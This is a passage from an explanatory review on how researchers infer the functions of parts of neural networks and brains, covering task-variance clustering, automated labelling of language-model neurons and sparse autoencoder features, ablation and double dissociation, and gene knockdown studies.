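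The measure also misses some units. If a unit stayed at 0.9 throughout task A and at 0.1 throughout task B, one could tell from its activity which task the network was performing, but its task variance would be zero in both. Yang and colleagues left such units out of the analysis. Other researchers have since adopted the measure, and *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* applies it to 20 networks that each perform several tasks.

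### From clusters to names

Yang and colleagues divided each unit's 20 task variances by the largest of them to get the unit's response profile. They then grouped the profiles with the k-means algorithm, which assigns each unit to the cluster with the most similar average profile, recalculates the averages, and repeats. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 30 and kept the one that separated the units most cleanly, which was about 15 in their main example.

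The researchers then described each cluster by the tasks in which its units varied most. For one cluster, these were the tasks that required pointing away from the stimulus. For two others, they were decisions about stimuli from one of the network's two sets of inputs, which stood in for two senses. Another cluster was active both when the network compared two simultaneous stimuli and when a delay separated them, which suggests that the network used the same units for both comparisons. The researchers also silenced each cluster to see which tasks the network then performed worse.

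As with the map of the cerebellum, the names could only come from the tasks on the list. The tasks also overlapped by design (several, for instance, differed only in whether there was a delay), so it was easy to notice that a cluster's tasks had something in common.

### Why some networks had no clusters

Yang and colleagues trained 256 more networks with different settings. Among those that learned all 20 tasks, the number of clusters ranged from the minimum of 2 to the maximum of 30. It depended mainly on the activation function, the fixed rule that turns a unit's total input into its activity. Some activation functions turn negative totals into zero, or nearly zero, and let activity grow without limit. More than 80% of the networks with these functions had over five clusters. About 80% of the networks with functions that level off, such as tanh, which keeps activity between −1 and 1, had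 only two. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found a similar contrast for one pair of tasks, with 74% of units specialised in a network with the first type of function and 30% in a tanh network.

Yang and colleagues had no explanation for this. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, suggest one that depends on whether activity can be negative. Two computations interfere less if they use perpendicular directions in activation space. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if multiplying them unit by unit gives products that add up to zero. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, and both patterns use both units. If activity can't be negative, the products can't be either, so they add up to zero only if every product is zero,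 which means no unit is active in both patterns. The computations then have to use separate units.

In tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues found similar clusters along directions that cut across the units. A researcher who looks only at single units would miss them and might wrongly conclude that the network has no specialised parts. The explanation doesn't seem complete, though, because one of the activation functions that Yang and colleagues tested levels off but never goes below zero, and networks with that function rarely formed many clusters either.

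### Patterns that several tasks share

Driscoll and colleagues also examined what the clusters compute. They trained networks on 15 related tasks and treated the state of the whole network as a point moving through activation space. A fixed point is a state that the network stays in as long as its input doesn't change. To remember the direction of a stimulus, the networks developed a ring of fixed points, one for each direction. The stimulus moved the state towards one part of the ring, where it stayed after the stimulus disappeared. When the network only had to remember which of two categories the stimulus belonged to, two fixed points were enough.

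Driscoll and colleagues call such patterns dynamical motifs, and propose them as a unit of computation larger than a neuron but smaller than the whole network. They found that networks reused the same motif for tasks that required the same kind of computation. To test this for a pair of tasks, they gradually changed the input that specifies one task into the input that specifies the other and tracked the fixed points. If the points moved without a sudden jump or a change in stability, they counted the motif as shared. Two tasks that involved sorting stimuli into categories passed this test. The test can't prove that two tasks use different motifs, because blending the inputs in another way might have avoided the jump.

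Much larger networks without noise also shared, so limited space was not the reason for sharing. Sharing made learning easier. One task required the network to remember a direction and then point the opposite way. A network already trained to remember in one task and to point away in another could learn this new task quickly by adjusting only the input that specifies the task. Networks that had never been trained to point away learned slowly or failed.

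The label "holds a direction in memory" is better than a list of the tasks in which a cluster is active, because it names an operation. But Driscoll and colleagues knew which operations to look for, since they had built the tasks from a short list of them, and their analysis relies on inputs that stay constant for a while. Neither condition holds for a language model, because nobody has a list of the operations needed to predict text and the model's input changes with every word.

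### Labels written by language models

Researchers who label the parts of a language model usually treat pieces of text as the conditions. A model can have hundreds of thousands of neurons, far too many for people to examine, so they automate the work:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text and record the passages in which the component is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, with the active words marked, and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
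3. Give only the description to a language model, along with new passages, and ask it to predict where the component will be active.
4. Compare the predictions with the component's real activity to give the description a score.

An early version of this procedure, *Network Dissection* (2017) by David Bau and colleagues, labelled units in image networks without a language model. It used pictures in which people had outlined more than a thousand concepts, such as "lamp" or "grass". For each unit, the researchers marked the areas that activated it most strongly and measured how much they overlapped with each concept. The best match became the label if the overlap was large enough. A unit that responded to something other than these concepts could only get a wrong label or none.

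In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write the descriptions instead of choosing them from a fixed list. They labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, and scored each description by the correlation between predicted and real activity. Only about 0.3% of the descriptions, just over 1,000, scored 0.8 or higher.

More recent work usually labels sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and often uses a simpler test in which the language model reads whole passages and predicts whether each one activates the component. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that didn't, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, with a quarter of the labels below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8. A label about adverbs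 of frequency, such as "often" and "sometimes", scored 0.94, while the label "Punctuation marks" scored 0.49.

Even a score of 0.8 overstates how well a label works on ordinary text, because most features are inactive in most passages. Suppose a label lets the language model recognise 80% of the passages that activate a feature and reject 80% of those that don't. If the feature is active in one passage out of 100, then among 10,000 passages the model will correctly pick out 80 and wrongly pick out 1,980, so fewer than 4% of the passages it picks out activate the feature. The score doesn't reflect this because the test uses equal numbers of both kinds of passage.

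### Why the strongest examples mislead

Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT that the apparent meaning of a direction or a single neuron can also change with the dataset the examples come from. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in each of several datasets and asked people what the sentences had in common. People often saw a clear pattern in each set, but the patterns differed between datasets.

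Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed this partly to the narrow range of sentences in each dataset. Suppose a neuron responds to both numbers and sadness. Its ten strongest examples might all be match results in a collection of sports reports, and all be expressions of grief in a collection of condolence letters. The labels "match results" and "grief" would each fit their ten examples perfectly, and testing either label on new passages from the same collection wouldn't reveal the mistake.

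The examples that activate a component most strongly also leave out most of its activity. Jing Huang and colleagues (2023) took a label to mean that a neuron is active on all the texts that fit the label, and only on those. A label can therefore fail on precision, the share of the texts activating the neuron that fit the label, or on recall, the share of the texts fitting the label that activate the neuron.

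A neuron labeled "years" might be active on 40 out of 100 texts that mention a year and on 20 texts that mention only prices. The label's precision would be 40/60, or 67%, and its recall would be 40%. The ten texts that activate the neuron most strongly could still all mention years, and someone who read only those would have no reason to suspect that it is inactive on most texts that mention a year and active on some that mention only prices.

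Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions in this way and found high error rates even among those with the highest scores. The original scores used correlation, which a few very strong activations can dominate, so a description could score well despite such errors. Huang and colleagues also changed the neurons' activity and found little or no evidence that the neurons affected the model's behaviour as the descriptions implied.

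### Choosing the components before labelling them

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, no short and simple label can have both high precision and high recall. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem by providing better components. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns a layer's activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, nearly all of which are zero. The second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results:

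x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where b is a constant and d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions. Training adjusts both halves so that the total is close to x. It also has to keep most of the strengths at zero. Earlier autoencoders did this with a penalty on the sum of the strengths, while the TopK type allows only a fixed number of features to be active.

Suppose French text puts two neurons in the state (1, 1) and legal text puts them in (1, −1). Neuron 1 responds equally to both, so neither "French" nor "legal" is a good label for it. An autoencoder could learn one feature with direction (1, 1) and another with direction (1, −1). Each kind of text would then activate only one feature, so each feature would have a simple label.

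Training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features, regardless of what the features mean. Researchers have hoped that this would find the features the model itself uses. If there is only one such set, different training runs should find it.

### Different runs find different features

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights. Since features have no fixed order, they used an algorithm to match the features of the two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with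 a cosine of at least 0.7.

In Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of an autoencoder's 32,768 features were shared between training runs. In Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder of about 131,000 features, only 30% were. The proportion of features unique to one run fell only slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

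The unshared features had lower label scores on average, but many were easy to interpret, which suggests that they are not just noise. One feature, with a label score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run responded to fragments of longer words, often in other languages. Someone with only the autoencoder from that run could easily have concluded that the model had no feature for these citations.

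Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the older type of autoencoder, which penalises the sum of the feature activations. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller autoencoders of that type had reported over 90% overlap. Overlap increased with longer training and decreased with more features. They conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up activation space, but not a complete list of the features a model uses.

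Agreement between autoencoders is also weak evidence if they started from the same random seed, as all the autoencoders in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, did. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed partly explains why another team found that features in neighbouring layers matched well.

### Features that split further

Researchers also hoped that sparse autoencoders would find features that cannot be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) tested this and whether the list of features was complete.

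Researchers tested whether a smaller autoencoder's set of features was complete by inserting features from a larger one. Some of the inserted features could replace similar ones already there. Others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, so they must have captured information it had missed.

To test whether features could be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first, rather than on a model's activations. Many of these directions were combinations of simpler ones, which often resembled features from a smaller autoencoder. A feature for Marie Curie, for example, might break down into directions for scientists, Poland and women. The label "Marie Curie" would still be accurate, but the feature would not be a basic unit.

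Larger autoencoders can also create the opposite problem, which researchers call feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose describe a general feature, "starts with the letter L", that appears alongside a specific one for "lion". When the text contains "lion", the specific feature may be active and the general one inactive. A researcher who labels the general feature from its strongest examples is unlikely to guess this exception.

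Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for another way to find basic units or choosing the size of autoencoder that suits the task.

### Is the disagreement only about the axes?

Other studies suggest that the runs agree more than these percentages imply. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Lan and colleagues found that the overall spaces covered by the features are similar, even in different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change from run to run contribute little to rebuilding the activations or predicting text, and that they cluster in small subspaces that recur across runs.

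A flat plane shows how this could happen. Suppose one run divides the plane with directions at 0 and 90 degrees, and another with directions at 50 and 140 degrees. Each direction is 50 degrees from its partner in the other run, a cosine of 0.64. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, the two runs would share no features, although both found the same plane. Labels for the individual directions would then depend on the seed, but a label for the plane as a whole might not.

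Ghosh and colleagues asked whether more data would make the features more consistent. They trained four types of autoencoder on three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one type on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of the features learned from 50 million.

More data can help autoencoders find the same features, but probably not enough. Ghosh and colleagues prove that autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will find the same features if the amounts are large enough and certain conditions hold, including that only one set of features is best. If two sets are equally good, autoencoders may find different ones however much data they are trained on. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on 8 billion tokens and found that only 42% of features were shared,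 although they used a different model and compared random seeds instead of amounts of data.

The usual measures of quality do not reveal this problem. Autoencoders trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million. Ghosh and colleagues also scored automatic labels by how well they predicted activity on new text, and these scores did not reliably improve with more data. In several cases, autoencoders trained on less data scored higher.

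The researchers also trained autoencoders on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, instead of sampled at random. The label scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but the autoencoders preserved the model's predictions less well. A high label score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, but is weak evidence that the model uses it. High scores would also be more meaningful if features from a network with random weights scored much lower.

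Before relying on a single feature, a researcher can at least check whether it recurs with other random seeds. Recurrence is limited evidence, because the method might produce the same error each time. Agreement with a quite different method, such as grouping components by their susceptibilities, would be more convincing.

### Grouping a language model's weights by skill

Researchers can group a language model's existing parts by task, as Yang and colleagues did with units, instead of inventing new ones. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) did this for three related models with about 7 billion parameters each in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*. The parts they grouped, which they call modules, are whole weight matrices, such as one of those used by a layer's attention heads.

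They began with 174 sets of multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT 3.5 read up to 100 questions from each set and listed the skills each one required, such as planning or working memory. The researchers then estimated how much each weight mattered for each set of questions, removed the least important weights, and recorded what share of every matrix was left. They adjusted this share for the resulting change in accuracy to get the matrix's importance for that set. The link between a skill and a matrix is

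the sum, over all question sets, of (questions needing the skill) × (importance of the matrix).

The researchers treated two matrices as strongly connected if both had strong links to the same skills, then used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into communities. They grouped the skills in a similar way, connecting two skills if both had strong links to the same matrices.

The communities of matrices differed in their mix of skills, but the groups of skills had almost no relation to the categories psychologists use, such as memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The agreement scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, on the same kind of scale as for the cerebellum maps, where 0 is chance agreement.

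Bhandari and colleagues then tested whether the communities were useful for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on particular material. For each community, they chose question sets that required its skills. They trained only the matrices in that community, an equal number of randomly chosen matrices, or all the matrices. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Training the community changed the weights most but had no clear advantage over training randomly chosen matrices.

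They conclude that skills in these models are spread widely and depend on many parts working together. The experiment somewhat supports this, but the parts of a model that can learn more about a skill are not necessarily the parts that already perform it. A random group of matrices might do well simply because it has enough adjustable weights to learn the new material.

The links between skills and matrices are also indirect, and the researchers never varied one skill while holding the others fixed. If planning and working memory were always needed for the same questions, each matrix would be linked equally to both skills, whatever the model did. The matrices are also coarse components, each containing tens of millions of weights. One matrix could hold many specialised parts, and its importance for a set of questions would average over all those parts.

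## Evidence from removing parts

A response profile shows when a component is active, but not what the system would lose without it. Researchers find that out by removing the component, which is called ablation. Damage to part of a brain is called a lesion, whether it comes from a stroke or an experiment, and removing a gene from a cell is called a knockout.

### From damage to a role

Suppose a stroke destroys a patch of a woman's brain and she can no longer recognise faces. If her neurologist concludes that the patch recognises faces, he is assuming that:

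1. the stroke damaged only this patch, and not, for example, nerve fibres that pass through it on their way between other regions;
2. the rest of her brain works as it did before, and no other region has failed or taken over the patch's work;
3. the test measures face recognition, and she isn't failing it because of poor eyesight or tiredness;
4. she has kept other abilities that are just as demanding, since otherwise the patch might supply something that every task needs;
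5. the patch contributes face recognition itself, rather than something that face recognition depends on.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. The patch might compare any similar-looking objects, and she might have noticed the problem with faces first because faces look so alike. Similarly, a transistor whose removal stops a chip from running one video game is not a part for playing that game.

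A patient who has lost one ability but kept another shows a single dissociation. This can happen even when both abilities depend on the same neurons, because one task may be harder than the other. Suppose that people recognise faces and objects with the same 100 neurons, but need 80 of them for faces and only 50 for objects. If a stroke destroys 30, the remaining 70 are enough for objects but not for faces. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the stroke had destroyed an area specialised for faces.

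However, no amount of damage to these neurons could leave someone unable to recognise objects but still able to recognise faces, because any number of working neurons that is enough for faces is also enough for objects. If another patient shows that pattern, difficulty alone cannot explain both cases, and the two patients together form a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists have found people with brain damage who can recognise most objects but not faces, and in 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a person with the reverse problem.

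### Double dissociations without modules

Neuropsychologists often took a double dissociation to mean that the brain has a separate module for each of the two abilities. One example came from deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which people make errors of meaning, such as reading "forest" as "tree". One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words correctly and did worse with concrete words, while another patient did better with concrete words. The two cases seemed to show that the brain handles abstract and concrete words separately.

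Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced the same pattern by damaging an artificial network that had no separate module for concrete or abstract words. The network learned to turn a word's spelling into a set of features that stood for its meaning. Feed-forward connections carried activity from the spelling towards the meaning, and recurrent connections fed activity back so that the network could settle on the right features. Damage to the feed-forward connections hurt abstract words more, and damage to the recurrent connections hurt concrete words more. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that Plaut had given the concrete words more features, so they made better use of the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones.

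Both sets of connections handled both kinds of word, so it would have been wrong to call them the "abstract-word module" and the "concrete-word module", even though the network did have two separable parts. The pattern also held only on average, because random damage to either set could sometimes produce either deficit. A single patient's trouble reading abstract words would therefore be poor evidence of which part was damaged.

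Juola and Plunkett went further in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*. Their network had a single route and a single mechanism, and they attributed its apparent double dissociations to chance. Suppose researchers damage 1,000 copies of a network at random, and the difference between a copy's scores on two tasks follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 copies will score more than 20 points higher on the first task than on the second, and about 23 will show the reverse. If researchers publish only the most striking cases, readers will see a convincing double dissociation.

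Some neuropsychologists and modellers have replied that Plaut's network did have two distinct pathways, so its double dissociation reflected real structure. Simulations of fully distributed networks, which have no such pathways, give this view some support, because several modellers concluded that these networks do not produce genuine double dissociations. Shallice, Glasspool and Houghton (1995) accepted that networks can blur the boundaries between modules, but used models of two parts of the spelling process to argue that evidence from brain damage is still informative. Nick Chater concluded that double dissociation is not a reliable general principle for revealing the structure of the mind, and that researchers have to judge each case on its merits alongside other evidence.

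Chater's view seems the most reasonable. A double dissociation is good evidence against explanations based only on task difficulty, but it doesn't determine which functions to assign to the parts. Juola and Plunkett's objection also applies less to artificial networks, because researchers can choose a component in advance, remove it from a fresh copy and test that copy on new data.

### Removing directions instead of neurons

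A network can contain separable functions even if no group of neurons is devoted to either of them. Saha and colleagues distinguish three ways in which two functions can be separable. Suppose that one function depends on a quantity a and another on a quantity b, and that a network stores both in two neurons:

| Kind of modularity | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | How to separate a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
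| By unit | a | b | Use the neurons as they are |
| By rotation | a + b | a − b | Turn the axes by 45 degrees |
| By linear map | a + b | b | Subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 to get a |

In the last row, changing a moves the network's state along one direction, and changing b moves it along another only 45 degrees away. A rotation keeps angles the same, so it cannot put a and b on perpendicular axes, but a linear map can because it may also stretch and slant the space. Saha and colleagues limit how much more the map can stretch some directions than others, because otherwise it could magnify tiny differences in activity. The three kinds are nested, since reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation (if reflections count as rotations), and a rotation is a linear map that doesn't stretch anything.

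The method looks for a map Q that turns the network's state h into

Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest),

where z_A should serve task A, z_B should serve task B, and z_rest holds everything else. During training, one simple readout tries to produce the correct answers to task A from z_A alone, while another does the same for task B from z_B. The researchers adjust Q and the readouts together to reduce the errors of both.

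They then test the map by ablation. At every moment of a trial, they apply Q, set z_A to zero, reverse the map and let the network continue. They do the same with z_B. The double dissociation index is

(the smaller intended drop in accuracy) − (the larger unintended drop),

or 0 if the result is negative. Using the smaller intended drop means that the index is high only if both ablations work.

In one of their experiments, based on a study of monkeys by Valerio Mante and colleagues, the network received noisy evidence about motion and colour, along with a signal indicating which one to report.

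| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops average 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones average 3.6 and 2.6. Subtracting the larger unintended drop from the smaller intended one gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. This is higher than it looks, because each question had two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% and accuracy could hardly fall by more than 37 points.

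Saha and colleagues also trained networks on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues' study. They mainly compared Anti, which requires pointing away from a stimulus, with DM1, which requires choosing the stronger of two stimuli. Some networks used tanh and others used softplus, an activation function that keeps activity above zero.

| How they divided the network | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
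| By unit, using task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| By rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| By bounded linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, an algorithm that searched for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. These networks therefore had separable functions that removing neurons could not have revealed. Driscoll and colleagues had suspected this when they found clusters that cut across the units.

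A flexible enough search might create such a separation by itself, particularly since the researchers periodically estimated the effect of ablation during training and kept the map with the best estimate. They measured the final index on new trials and ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, random maps with the same amount of stretching had an average index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers had 0.010. As one would expect, the method also failed when both tasks required choosing the stronger stimulus and one only added a delay, with the index never exceeding about 0.05.

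Single directions were a poor guide to what the network relied on. The researchers found the direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the one that best predicted the colour evidence. Each accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in the evidence it predicted, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The separation between motion and colour reached full strength only when the researchers removed subspaces of about 15 to 20 dimensions, out of 256.

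The method also requires researchers to name both functions before the search begins. It can show that Anti and DM1 depend on different subspaces, but it can't discover a function that nobody listed. The label "Anti subspace" identifies the task that needs the subspace, but not what the subspace does. The subspace might reverse directions, or do anything else that Anti requires and DM1 doesn't.

Saha and colleagues report similar separations between content and style in image models and between syntax and meaning in language models. Their evidence comes from retrieval, although their abstract describes the results as dissociations under ablation. For language, they trained the map to place paraphrases close together in a meaning subspace, and sentences with the same grammar but different words close together in a syntax subspace. They then checked which sentences were nearest to each other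 in each subspace. In GPT-2 XL, the meaning subspace was 95% worse than the syntax subspace at finding sentences with matching grammar, and the syntax subspace was 79% worse than the meaning subspace at finding paraphrases. When the map could only reorder the neurons, there was no difference between the subspaces.

These results show that the subspaces carry different information, but not that the models use them separately. To show that, researchers would have to remove one subspace, such as the content subspace, and check whether the model can still recognise textures but not objects. Saha and colleagues suggest this as a next step.

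### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, searched language models for an equivalent of the human language network, a set of brain regions that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. They used the same kind of localiser as neuroscientists, with 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They treated each number in the output of each transformer block as a unit and picked the units whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. One of the models has 131,072 such units, so the top 1% contains about 1,300 and the top 0.125% about 160.

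The researchers set the chosen language units to zero in ten models and tested the models on three collections of language tasks. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen units from the rest of the model, and repeated this three times. Removing 0.125% of the units lowered scores by about 0.8 standard deviations when they were language units and by 0.1 when they were random. With 1% of its language units removed, one model continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", though it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed instead.

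Performance fell far more on judging whether sentences are grammatical than on deciding whether a passage answers a question. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localisers for demanding reasoning, comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for theory of mind, comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Only three of ten models showed clear specialisation for reasoning, and four for theory of mind.

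This is strong evidence that the language units matter, but it doesn't show a dissociation between language and other abilities. Some people with damage to their language areas can still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. Researchers can't easily show the same in a language model, because the model receives every task as text. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails every task.

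*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also questions whether the chosen units are a language network, because setting units to zero can disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to their role. Suppose a unit's activity is normally close to 50, whatever the text. Setting it to zero puts the model in a state that never occurred in training, which may disrupt all the later computation. The localiser may have picked out such outliers, whereas a random sample would contain few. A test that replaced each unit's activity with its average would disturb the model less.

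The units chosen by the localiser also look less special in later comparisons. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images. They compared the effects of removing the most active units, random units and the least active units. Removing the least active units sometimes did more damage than removing the most active ones. Contrary to their labels, units from the mathematics localiser often mattered more for theory of mind than units from the theory-of-mind localiser did.

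The comparison with random units also depends on how many units researchers remove. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the 0.5% of units most closely linked to syntax lowered scores on a grammar test by 5.3%, compared with 1.0% for random units. With 5% of units removed, the drops were 15.2% and 12.7%. Removing that many units at random does so much harm that it hides most of the difference.

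Comparing two languages avoids the problem that every task requires language. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed Chinese-selective or English-selective neurons from 17 models and measured how well the models then predicted sentences in each language. Removing the Chinese-selective neurons worsened predictions more for Chinese than for English in all 17 models, but removing the English-selective neurons reliably had the opposite effect in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation.

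However, the sum of the two differences was positive in all 17 models. This sum can separate selectivity from difficulty. Suppose that removing either set of neurons hurts its own language by 1 unit more than the other, but that any damage also hurts Chinese by an extra 1.2 units. Removing the Chinese neurons then hurts Chinese by 2.2 units more than English, while removing the English neurons hurts English by 0.2 units less than Chinese. Both removals hurt Chinese more, so there is no double dissociation, but the extra 1.2 cancels out in the sum, which is 2.2 − 0.2 = 2. The models may therefore have had parts for English that went undetected because Chinese was more easily damaged. When the researchers changed how they measured a neuron's importance, the only conclusion that held was that most models have some localised structure for particular languages.

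Such structure may be built on a larger shared system. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing about 1% of the parameters, taken from a core shared by the languages, disrupted six models in every language tested. Removing parameters that mattered for one language had smaller, more selective effects.

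### Finding the weights that are enough

Ablation shows that a system needs a component, but not that the component is enough to do the task. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, developed a method that tests both. They freeze a trained network's weights and learn a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They train the mask so that the network does a chosen task well, with a penalty for keeping weights. The weights that remain are enough for the task. They then invert the mask, which removes exactly those weights, and test what the network can still do.

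In one experiment, a recurrent network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. It gave only the last two digits of each sum, so a random guess at either would be right 1% of the time.

| Weights kept | a + b correct | c + d correct |
|---|---|---|
| Those for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those for a + b | 2% | 100% |
| Those for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for c + d | 99% | 2% |

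This is an almost perfect double dissociation, but both parts do addition. The network had learned the same operation twice because the numbers entered and left through different units. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply numbers that entered through the same units, the two operations shared many weights near the input and output and fewer in between. A double dissociation can therefore separate two copies of one function as easily as two different functions.

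The method also found specialised parts that other methods had missed. For image networks, Csordás and colleagues trained a mask on pictures from nine of ten classes, so that it removed weights needed only for the tenth. Accuracy then fell sharply on the tenth class but barely fell on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues had rarely found that removing a cluster of neurons reduced accuracy on particular classes. The results may differ because Hod and colleagues chose clusters by their connections or activity, while Csordás and colleagues chose weights by what the network needed them for.

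Because researchers train the masks, a mask might select weights that can do the task but that the intact network doesn't rely on. Inverting the mask helps detect this, since removing such weights should do little harm. But this check works well only if the tasks use separate weights. If addition and multiplication share a weight, removing everything that addition needs will damage multiplication too.

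### Parts that cover for each other

An ablation can also miss a role completely. If a heating controller has two interchangeable thermometers, removing one changes nothing because the other still measures the temperature. But if the controller compares the two readings and shuts down unless it receives both, removing one stops the heating, which can make that thermometer seem to do more than measure temperature.

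| Removed | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | works | works |
| Thermometer 1 | works | fails |
| Thermometer 2 | works | fails |
| Both | fails | fails |

In the first version, only removing both thermometers reveals their role. In the second, each thermometer seems to be responsible for the whole of the heating. To detect such cases, researchers calculate

(loss from removing both) − (loss from removing 1) − (loss from removing 2).

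Researchers can measure how two parts interact by taking the performance lost when both are removed and subtracting the losses from removing each one alone. If a working system scores 1 and a failed one 0, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either part is enough, and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are necessary. It is 0 when the parts contribute independently.

Removing parts in combination requires many more experiments than removing them one at a time. A model with 1,000 attention heads has 499,500 pairs of heads, and testing every pair would still miss a function that any one of three parts can perform, because one of the three would always remain.

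Yeast has about 6,000 genes, and in good laboratory conditions it can survive the loss of any one of roughly four fifths of them. In 2003, Zhenglong Gu and colleagues reported that deleting a yeast gene was less likely to be fatal if the gene had a duplicate. For example, the genes RAS1 and RAS2 both help control growth, and yeast can survive losing either one but normally not both. The two aren't fully interchangeable, because cells without RAS2 grow poorly on foods they cannot ferment. A gene that seems dispensable may therefore have a duplicate, or it may matter in a condition the biologist didn't test.

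In language models, researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues found an example in 2022 when they studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" to the output. When the researchers disabled these heads, others that had contributed little began to copy the name. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that whole attention layers could compensate for one another. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage compensation.

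Backup heads are harder to identify than redundant parts that are always active. They do little in the intact model, so measuring their normal contribution or removing them doesn't show what they can do. Researchers have to disable the main heads first and then look for components whose contribution changes. It is also unclear how to label a backup head, since it may have an entirely different role in the intact model.

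### Labelling genes by everything that changes

Most ablation studies measure only one or two abilities, but biologists can record thousands of effects of each removal at once. In Perturb-seq, they turn down a different gene in each of many cells, then measure the expression of thousands of genes in every cell. A molecular tag shows which gene they targeted in each cell. The results form a table with a row for each gene they turned down and a column for each gene whose expression they measured.

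In 2022, Joseph Replogle and colleagues studied the effects of reducing the activity of nearly 10,000 genes, using more than 2.5 million human cells. They grouped genes that produced similar effects, and used the known genes in a group to suggest roles for the unknown ones. For example, reducing the activity of C7orf26, a poorly understood gene, had similar effects to doing so for parts of Integrator, a group of proteins that helps to process RNA. Further experiments confirmed that the protein made from C7orf26 belongs to Integrator.

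This is a form of guilt by association, but it has a better basis than linking genes because their activity rises and falls together, since the researchers caused the changes they compared. A full profile also helps to distinguish genes that look alike in a single test. For instance, two knockdowns may both slow a cell's growth, one by disrupting protein production and the other by damaging the cell's energy supply.

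The profiles still contain indirect effects. If losing a gene stresses the cell, many of the changes will come from the stress response rather than from the loss of the gene's own function, so unrelated genes may look similar. Turning down a gene also leaves some of its product in the cell, which may be enough to do its usual job. Many genes had no clear effect on expression. Such a gene might do nothing in that type of cell, or a duplicate might take over.

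## Evidence from replacing or driving a part's activity

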